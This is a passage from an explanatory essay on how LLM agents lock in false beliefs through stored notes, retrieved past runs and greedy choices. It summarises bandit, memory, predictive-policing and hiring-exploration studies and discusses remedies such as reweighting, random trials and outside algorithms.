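At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini made finding the tea a goal several times and spent many hours searching for it or trying to hand it over.

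The search could hardly correct the belief, because a player would expect to find a building without tea both if the tea didn't exist and if it were in another building. As long as the goal stayed in the notes, each room without tea was a reason to look in the next one.

The case shows that a false statement in an agent's notes can survive a lot of contrary experience. But this belief almost certainly came from descriptions of the remakes in the training data, so the case doesn't show how agents form false beliefs from their own results. It also doesn't establish that the notes kept the belief going, because nobody replayed the same stretch with the tea deleted from the goals, and the model might have thought of the tea again anyway. In a second run, with a prompt to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, the model avoided several confusions of this kind, which suggests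 that knowledge from training was a large part of the problem. One model's trouble in one game is also too little evidence to estimate how common such fixations are.

### Retrieving the agent's own past runs

Some agents store whole runs instead of lessons. Before a new task, the software retrieves the most similar earlier tasks and shows the model its own choices from them as examples.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that earlier task. Xiong and colleagues call this pattern *experience-following*, and they also found it with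 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this correlation isn't a fault in itself, but it does harm when the stored runs contain errors. The researchers varied which of its own runs each agent added to its initial 100 or 180 examples. The figures are success rates over the whole series of tasks.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
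|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that were close enough to the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health and driving agents did worse when they stored every run than when they learned nothing. Strict selection of runs more than doubled the health agent's success rate. Storing only the runs that a language model approved also helped the health agent, but the driving agent did worse with those runs than with its original examples.

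In a further experiment with the driving agent, the researchers traced the damage to the content of the stored runs. They retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's own answers with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. When it had been storing every run, the performance gap between the two versions widened as the series went on, as one would expect if errors were passing from stored runs into new ones, which the agent then stored too.

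Selecting good runs works in these tasks because a good run is worth copying, but it wouldn't help the hiring agent from the invented town. Suppose that agent stores its successful hires and retrieves the four most similar ones before filling each doctor's post. It sees four Tufa doctors who did well and hires a fifth. Every record is accurate and would pass the strictest check, but none describes a doctor from another village. Retrieval could make this worse. If the agent once hired a successful Weki doctor, the full transcript would include that result, but a search that returns only four records may omit it.

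### From a lesson to a run and back to a lesson

An agent that stores both lessons and runs can also preserve a mistake through what *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls *error reproduction*. The agent acts on a false lesson, and the software stores the run. Later the agent reads that run, mistakes the action for good practice and writes a new lesson with the same error. Deleting the original lesson wouldn't stop this, because the runs it shaped would still be in memory.

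They compared agents that wrote advice for each task from their stored runs. Some agents threw the advice away afterwards, and others kept it for later tasks. The success rates on new tasks were:

| Model and task | Advice thrown away | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks in a text game | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks in a text game | 96.0% | 92.7% |
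| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Both groups wrote advice, so the harm came from storing it and using it again. The loss was much larger for Llama 4 Scout, which was also the weaker model at these tasks. Error reproduction is only one possible reason for the harm, because advice written for one task may suit the next one badly even if it contains no error. Lessons associated with poor results did tend to follow earlier lessons of the same kind, but this doesn't prove that the old lessons caused the new ones.

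These results seem to conflict with those of Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank. Across three models and three sets of tasks, agents in this study averaged 53.5 per cent when they stored only runs and 49.0 per cent when they stored only lessons. In ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.8 per cent on WebArena with lessons and 42.1 per cent with stored runs. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions for writing lessons, and Nakayashiki's results show how much the choice of model and a few sentences of instruction can matter. Whether a lesson is more useful than the run it came from therefore seems to depend on which model writes it and what instructions that model is given.

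## Correcting a deployed agent

The researchers who ran these experiments knew which option was better, but a company that deploys an agent usually doesn't, so it has to notice a false belief before it can correct one. Two common checks are the agent's score and a count of its decisions over many runs, and both can miss a false belief.

### A score that looks normal

Suppose a company runs many copies of an agent. One copy in six has settled on an option that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the rest use one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The average success rate is then 68.3 per cent, which looks suspicious only to someone who already knows that 70 per cent is possible.

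*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared standard algorithms with versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, before and after training. Each one chose among five options with noisy payoffs, in 64 runs of 300 rounds each.

| Who chose | Average payoff | Runs that never chose the best option from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 25.0% |
| Greedy algorithm with 10% random choices | 0.90 | 0% |
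| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.79 | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 9.4% |

The greedy algorithm stopped choosing the best option in a quarter of its runs, yet its average payoff was only 3 per cent below that of UCB, the algorithm that favours options with few results. In a single run, noise in the payoffs typically moves the average by about 0.06, twice the difference between the two algorithms' averages.

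Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that, with 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds each, rewards were too noisy to separate good explorers from bad ones. They instead counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never picks the best option again after a certain round. With their plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in over 60 per cent of its 500-round runs.

A company that doesn't know which option is best can't count suffix failures, but it can check the log for options that the agent dropped after very few trials. If the agent tried option B only once, 200 rounds ago, it has almost no evidence about B, whatever B scored.

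### An even total

Suppose four copies of the hiring agent each fill ten doctors' posts, and early luck led each copy to favour a different village.

| | Tufa | Aima | Reku | Weki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Copy 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An auditor who looks only at the totals will find no bias. But if a copy assigned its ten posts by lot, the chance that some village would get seven or more of them is 1.4 per cent. The chance of this in all four copies is about 1 in 26 million. The auditor therefore needs to measure unevenness within each run before averaging over runs, as Wu and colleagues' stratification index does.

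Real models produce this pattern. When Choi and colleagues made both peers right exactly half the time, the models still tended to send nearly all their questions to one peer. These preferences can cancel out in an average over many runs, because some runs favour one peer and some favour the other.

An even total helps a Weki doctor who can apply to all four employers, but not one who lives in a town where a single agent, with a single memory, does all the hiring.

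*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) proposes detecting early commitment by running the same task several times and comparing the model's internal activity at the same step of each run. If the activity is very similar early on, the model may have settled on one reading of the task before seeing most of the evidence. This method requires access to the model's internals, which many companies don't have. It might also miss early commitment in the hiring agents, because copies that had settled on different villages might differ in their internal activity.

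### Telling the agent that it is wrong

These beliefs may be easy to remove, because they are in text and more text can change them. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, debate changed over half of GPT-5's stated beliefs on moral and safety questions. Ten rounds of one-sided persuasion with facts and arguments shifted 72.7 per cent of its stated beliefs and 43.3 per cent of its behaviour, measured by the actions it chose. For Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion shifted 27.2 per cent of stated beliefs and 37.8 per cent of behaviour.

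The models' stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. An operator who stops correcting an agent as soon as it agrees may therefore have changed its statements more than its actions, so the agent's next choices are a better check than its agreement.

Even if an agent is easy to correct, somebody must first notice its false belief and know the truth. Geng and colleagues themselves warn that beliefs may change silently as text accumulates. An agent that is easy to correct will also accept false corrections, especially since models can give too much weight to advice that contradicts them.

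As with the false notes in BeanFest, a false warning does more lasting harm than false praise. Operators should therefore have much better evidence before telling an agent to stop using something than before telling it to try something.

### Clearing or editing the record

Clearing the context removes a false belief along with everything else the agent has learned there. It doesn't change the policy that produced the belief. In the earlier example with options at 60 and 70 per cent, a greedy learner that starts again has at least a one in six chance of getting stuck on the worse option. If the agent has saved notes or past runs, the belief may survive in them.

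Editing an agent's memory preserves more of its information. An operator can replace "B is unreliable" with "B failed once in one trial; A succeeded 18 times in 30". Krishnamurthy and colleagues found only one set-up that made a model explore well, which combined GPT-4, a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a history summarized as counts and averages. Without the summary, it failed. But counts aren't always enough, because Choi and colleagues' models had them and still locked in. Better instructions for writing lessons can also keep some bad conclusions out of the memory.

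Another approach is to give old results less weight over time. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a controller that picks actions for an agent with a memory. For each action, it keeps two running totals, one for the amount of evidence and one for the rewards. At every update, it multiplies the old totals by a *forgetting factor* γ, which is at most 1. With a γ of 0.99, a result counts for 37 per cent as much after a hundred updates.

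Fading can bring back a neglected option only if the software also applies it to options the agent isn't choosing. Both totals for B then shrink together, so B's estimate stays the same but rests on less and less evidence. An algorithm that explores uncertain options will eventually try B again. But sound knowledge fades too, so the agent will keep retesting options that really are bad.

### Showing the agent what it missed

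BeanFest players learned good and bad beans equally well when they were shown what the beans they refused would have done. An agent can get the same kind of feedback when it can run both options on the same job. Exporting a sales report with two tools takes twice as much work as using one, but it harms nobody and shows which tool works. Most decisions about people can't be tested this way. An employer, for example, can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

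A deployed agent sometimes gets partial information from sources other than its own actions. For example, police find crimes where they patrol, but residents also report crimes in places without patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied how far such reports can correct software that decides where to send officers.

The model is an urn with a ball for every recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, the software draws a ball at random, sends an officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. An area with more recorded crimes thus gets more visits, which produce more records.

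If the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely, from none in area A to all of them. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the software ends up sending almost every patrol to the area with the higher rate.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using the city's police records and estimates of drug use. Dividing patrols in proportion to the estimated crime rates would send 56.7 per cent of them to the higher-crime area, but the urn model ended up sending all of them there. When residents' reports count equally, the researchers' formula gives about 60 per cent, so in this case partial feedback from outside the loop corrects most of the error. That result assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas, but Ensign and colleagues point out that crime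 reporting is noisy and skewed by area.

### Weighting results by how the agent got them

The urn goes wrong because the software counts crimes and ignores how many visits it took to find them. An agent that calculates success rates wouldn't make exactly this mistake. But an agent whose memory returns only successful past hires could, because it would see many successful Tufas and few successful Wekis without seeing how many of each it had hired.

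Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the records. Suppose that 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and 10 per cent to area B, and that a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in either area. On a given day, the chance of recording a crime is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in B. The software then discards 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's. The chance of recording a crime and keeping the record is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 in A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 in B, so the remaining records correctly show equal crime rates.

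Alternatively, the software can keep every record but give it less weight as visits become more frequent. Either way, the correction changes the data that goes into the system, so the system itself can stay the same. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected version still fluctuated, but around the right division. All of the tests were simulations, and no police force tried the remedy.

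Reweighting works only if the system keeps choosing every option some of the time. If officers never visit area B, there are no records from it to weight. If an agent picks an option once in a hundred decisions, each result from that option is counted a hundred times, so one lucky success can distort the estimate. The operator also needs to know how likely each choice was when the agent made it, which an ordinary transcript doesn't show.

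### What random trials cost

The direct way to keep collecting evidence is to reserve a share of decisions for trials the agent would not otherwise run. How much the agent gives up by running them depends on their purpose.

In the earlier example, the agent knows that A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but after one failure it puts B at 1/3, when B's true rate is 70 per cent. After n more trials of B, with an average of 0.7n successes, the estimate is (1 + 0.7n)/(3 + n). It reaches 0.6 when

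1 + 0.7n = 0.6 × (3 + n), which gives n = 8.

Eight forced trials therefore bring B level with A on average, and a ninth puts it ahead. If 5 per cent of decisions are trials of B, eight trials take 8/0.05 = 160 decisions. If the software instead picks between A and B at random in its trials, half the trials go to A and the wait doubles to 320 decisions.

How soon B takes the lead depends heavily on luck. It leads after three trials if all three succeed, which happens 34 per cent of the time, and the chance that it leads at some point within the first eight is about 65 per cent. Once B leads, a greedy agent starts using it for ordinary decisions and so learns about it much faster, although a few early failures could still put it behind again.

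An auditor who wants statistical proof that B is better needs far more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 353

trials of each option. Slightly more cautious formulas give up to about 375. The agent's ordinary decisions supply the results for A, but at a 5 per cent share it takes about 7,000 decisions to collect enough for B.

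The auditor can sometimes finish sooner, because by then the agent would have thousands of results for A. If A's cases are comparable with B's, the auditor needs only about 180 trials of B, which take 3,600 decisions to collect. But if the agent tends to give A the easy cases, the auditor can trust only the random trials of both options and needs about 700 of them, which take 14,000 decisions. An agent can therefore correct its choice long before an auditor could prove that the original choice was wrong.

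Exploration also reduces the number of successes after the agent's beliefs have become correct. If the agent keeps giving 5 per cent of its decisions to the worse of these two options, it loses 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per decision, or five per thousand. A purely greedy learner loses a hundred per thousand in the runs where it gets stuck, and it gets stuck in at least 17 per cent of runs, so its average loss is at least 17 per thousand. In a long task with these options, an agent that always explores 5 per cent of the time therefore loses fewer successes on average than a greedy one.

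Random trials don't always increase an agent's earnings. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the algorithm that chose at random in 10 per cent of rounds never abandoned the best option, but it earned 0.90 per round, while the purely greedy one earned 1.01. There were five options, so most random picks were poor. Random trials reduce earnings least when there are few options, or when the software stops testing those that have already failed many times.

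Copies of an agent that share a record can also divide the trials among themselves. A few trials can inform every copy that reads the results, as with the few optimistic customers in the review example. Twenty copies would each make only eight of 160 decisions.

Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for planned trials because it adds errors everywhere instead of testing the neglected option. Wang and colleagues warn that the noise may just make models break the required answer format.

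### Letting an algorithm choose

A more targeted approach is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, choose which tool, method or helper to try. The software keeps count of each option's results and chooses using an algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling. The model still writes the code or answers the question.

*AEL* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. Before each task, the software uses Thompson sampling to pick the agent's tools and memory policy.

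In the running example, a learner using Thompson sampling would soon return to B. Suppose A has succeeded in 18 of 30 trials and B has failed in its only one. The learner draws a success rate for each option at random from its beliefs, and B's is higher about 17 per cent of the time, so it tries B about once in six rounds until new results change its beliefs. A greedy learner in the same position would almost certainly never try B again.

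Describing the algorithm to the model and asking it to follow it is less reliable. In an example from *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma 2 27B wrote down the UCB formula for a set of buttons and correctly gave every untried button an infinite score. It then pressed green, the only button it had tried, because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

Choi and colleagues tested an outside algorithm on more realistic work. They gave ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B the same question and gave each copy a different text passage. Only two of the passages contained the evidence needed to answer. In each of five rounds, every copy picked another copy to consult and then revised its answer. They shuffled the passages for every question, so no copy was always the best to ask.

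When the models chose for themselves, they often kept consulting the same copy, and they did worse than if they had picked at random. The researchers' algorithm, which they call MACE, instead scores each possible helper as

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The vector x describes the situation, including how much the helper's last answer differs from the agent's own. The first term predicts how useful the helper will be. The second term is larger when the algorithm has few results from similar situations, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. Over the five rounds, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 15.0 to 31.3 per cent. The algorithm also beat the alternatives on new questions after the researchers had stopped updating it.

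Stronger models also concentrated their choices on fewer partners. In a group that answered hard science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. It therefore had almost no results from the other small models to compare with Qwen's, though Qwen may have been the most useful of them.

MACE learns from a reward that depends on the correct answers. A deployed agent often doesn't have those answers, and an outside algorithm can't make up for a missing or misleading measure of success.

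The language model may not be needed to make the choice. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, turned texts such as customers' complaints into lists of numbers and gave these to ordinary bandit algorithms. The algorithms were at least as accurate as methods in which a language model chose, at a fraction of the cost. On a simulated film recommendation task, a simple algorithm did better when the reward was a straightforward function of numbers, but methods that used a language model did better when the reward depended on the meaning of reviews.

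Their own method asks the language model to predict each option's reward several times. An algorithm then picks the option with the highest sum of the predictions' average and standard deviation, which makes it explore options on which the predictions disagree. A confident false belief could still go uncorrected. If the model predicts every time that a Weki doctor will fail, the standard deviation is close to zero and adds hardly anything to that option's score.

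### Exploration in a real firm's hiring data

The best evidence on people comes from Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2025). They used a Fortune 500 firm's recruiting records for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to study which applicants an algorithm should pick for a first interview.

One algorithm used supervised learning. It predicted from past results how likely each applicant was to be hired, and picked those with the highest chances. It updated its predictions using the outcomes of its picks, but never picked an applicant in order to gather information. The other algorithm used upper confidence bound (UCB). Between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it favored the one whose prediction was less certain.

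| Who picked applicants for interview | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Estimated share later hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration with UCB produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than supervised learning. It produced more hires than the firm's recruiters did, and it selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. UCB had no diversity target, but it gave extra credit for unfamiliar combinations of characteristics, which were more common among applicants from groups that the firm had rarely interviewed. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees rose even when the algorithm wasn't given race, ethnicity or gender.

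The study is missing the same kind of data as the agents. The firm knew the outcomes only for people it had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate how the others would have done. They used the outcomes of similar applicants, and they also used the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. Each method indicated that the algorithms picked better than the recruiters did, but nobody tried either algorithm in live hiring. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it reflects the firm's later judgements.

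In a further simulation, Li and colleagues varied how promising applicants were over time, and the exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. A firm that never interviews people from a group can't notice that the group's applicants have become stronger.

Exploration improved diversity at this firm because the algorithm had something to learn. In the invented town, where every village was equally able, Thompson sampling still stratified the jobs more than people did. An operator who wants an even distribution there has to make it a separate goal, for instance with the diversity bonus.

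### Testing whether exploration is needed

Exploration is wasteful if ordinary decisions already provide enough variety. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) designed *Greedy-First*, a method that starts without exploration and adds it only when the data show a need.

The method assumes that each option's reward is a weighted sum of the features of the case, such as a patient's age and test results. At first, the algorithm always chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. It also tests whether each option has received cases that vary enough to determine all of its weights. The standard measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that summarizes the option's cases, which is low if the cases hardly vary in even one respect. As long as this number grows steadily for every option, the estimates are converging and the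 algorithm keeps choosing the option with the highest predicted reward. If the number grows too slowly for any option, the algorithm switches to a standard exploration method.

In the example with no features, the number is how many times the agent has tried each option. A's count rises every round while B's stays at one, so the test would soon detect that the agent isn't learning about B, even without evidence that B is better.

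Bastani and colleagues note that when the test raises an alarm, a person can decide whether to explore the neglected option or drop it for good. The test is therefore useful even to an operator who doesn't want software to experiment automatically. They prove that the method keeps the usual guarantee on long-run regret and explores less on average than algorithms that always explore. They also cite an analysis of 524 datasets in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400, so needless exploration can worsen results.

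A language model doesn't keep a weighted sum for each option, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. An operator can still run a rough version of the test by checking the log for which options the agent has tried, how often, and on how wide a range of cases.

### Training models to explore

An outside algorithm needs a fixed list of options and a numerical score for each result. Many tasks provide neither, so researchers have tried to train the model itself to explore.

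Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models on bandit tasks of 50 rounds. They trained some on worked examples of UCB calculations and others by reinforcement learning, using either the payoffs or a reward of 1 for each choice that matched UCB's. The trained 7B models did about as well as UCB on average, and they still did well in tasks six times as long.

But the trained models had also become greedier. The untrained model never abandoned the best option for good, whereas the one rewarded for matching UCB did so in six of 64 runs (9.4 per cent). UCB itself did so in three. The difference between three and six could be chance, but the increase from none to six is harder to explain that way.

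The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. UCB adds a bonus of C√(log t/n) to an option's average payoff, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often it has tried the option. The model came to use C√(log(n + 1)/n) instead. If C is 0.5 and the agent has tried an option once, UCB's bonus for that option grows from 0.76 in round 10 to 1.19 in round 300, so UCB will eventually try it again. The model's bonus stays at 0.42 until the agent tries the option again.

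Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the training signal. Late in a run, UCB has learned most of what it needs and usually picks the option with the best average. A model that just picks the option with the best average will therefore match UCB most of the time. UCB explores in only a few rounds, and those are the important ones for learning to explore.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a task separately, so a failed attempt earns nothing even if it reveals how to succeed next time. Their method gives the model up to three attempts in a row, with a written reflection after each failure, and passes credit backwards. The return for attempt n is

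G_n = g_n + γg_(n+1) + γ²g_(n+2) + …,

where g is the reward from an attempt and γ was 0.6. If the first attempt fails and the second earns 1, the first gets credit for 0.6. The model can therefore profit from using its first attempt to find things out.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way on three tasks. It beat versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. It also performed better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

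The training also rewarded the reflections according to how well the next attempt went, which could discourage an agent from writing useless lessons after bad luck. However, the model always restarted the same task and found out whether it had succeeded. A hiring agent can't take back its first hire and try again. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test whether their model would give up a false belief that still brought good results.

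### Who bears the cost

A failed trial of a software tool wastes some time and money. When the decision is about a person, any harm from the trial falls on that person, while the benefit goes to the organisation and to people who come later. For example, Bastani and colleagues point out that it may be unethical for a doctor to choose a treatment other than the one that looks best for a patient, even if doing so would help future patients.

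An exploratory decision can benefit the person it concerns. An applicant from a neglected group, for example, gains from an unexpected interview. Whoever would otherwise have had that place loses out, and so does the firm if the interview leads nowhere. Greedy hiring harms capable applicants whom the firm never considers. Because they don't show up in the firm's results, this harm is easy to overlook when someone proposes to avoid experiments.

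The stage at which an organisation explores also matters. *Hiring as Exploration* placed its experiments at the first interview, where a mistake wastes a few hours. Making the same share of final hiring decisions at random would be much harder to justify. An agent can similarly try an unfamiliar tool on a copy of the data, or on a task that is easy to undo. Where no safe trial exists, the operator may have to accept that the agent's opinion of an option rests on little evidence, and record that rather than let the agent treat its guess as knowledge.

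### When transcripts become training data

All these remedies are easier to apply while the belief is only in text. Developers also train new models on records of agents' work, and a belief that enters a model's weights this way reaches every copy of that model.

Ensign and colleagues describe this as normal for many older systems. An organisation trains a model, acts on its predictions, and adds the results to the data for the next version, which then learns from cases that the previous version selected. If the hiring agent's forty rounds go into the next training set, they will give the new version good evidence about Tufa doctors and almost none about the rest.

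What the new model learns depends on how many runs the developer collects. Thousands of runs with different favourites might leave it with no preference for any one village, but it could still learn to pick a favourite early and stay with it, because the runs would contain many examples of agents doing so. Chen and colleagues' models became greedier even though they learned from UCB, and transcripts from greedy agents would contain even less exploration to imitate. If most of the runs come from a single agent with one long memory, the new model could also learn that agent's favourite.

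A pooled audit would then start to detect the bias, because every copy would be biased in the same direction. By then, the bias would be harder to remove.

When collecting transcripts, developers can reduce the risk by marking which decisions were random trials, recording how likely the agent was to make each choice, and giving extra weight to results from rarely chosen options, as in the policing remedy. This information is hard to add later, because developers can't tell from a transcript containing only "hired the Tufa applicant, who did well" whether the agent had any chance of choosing someone else.
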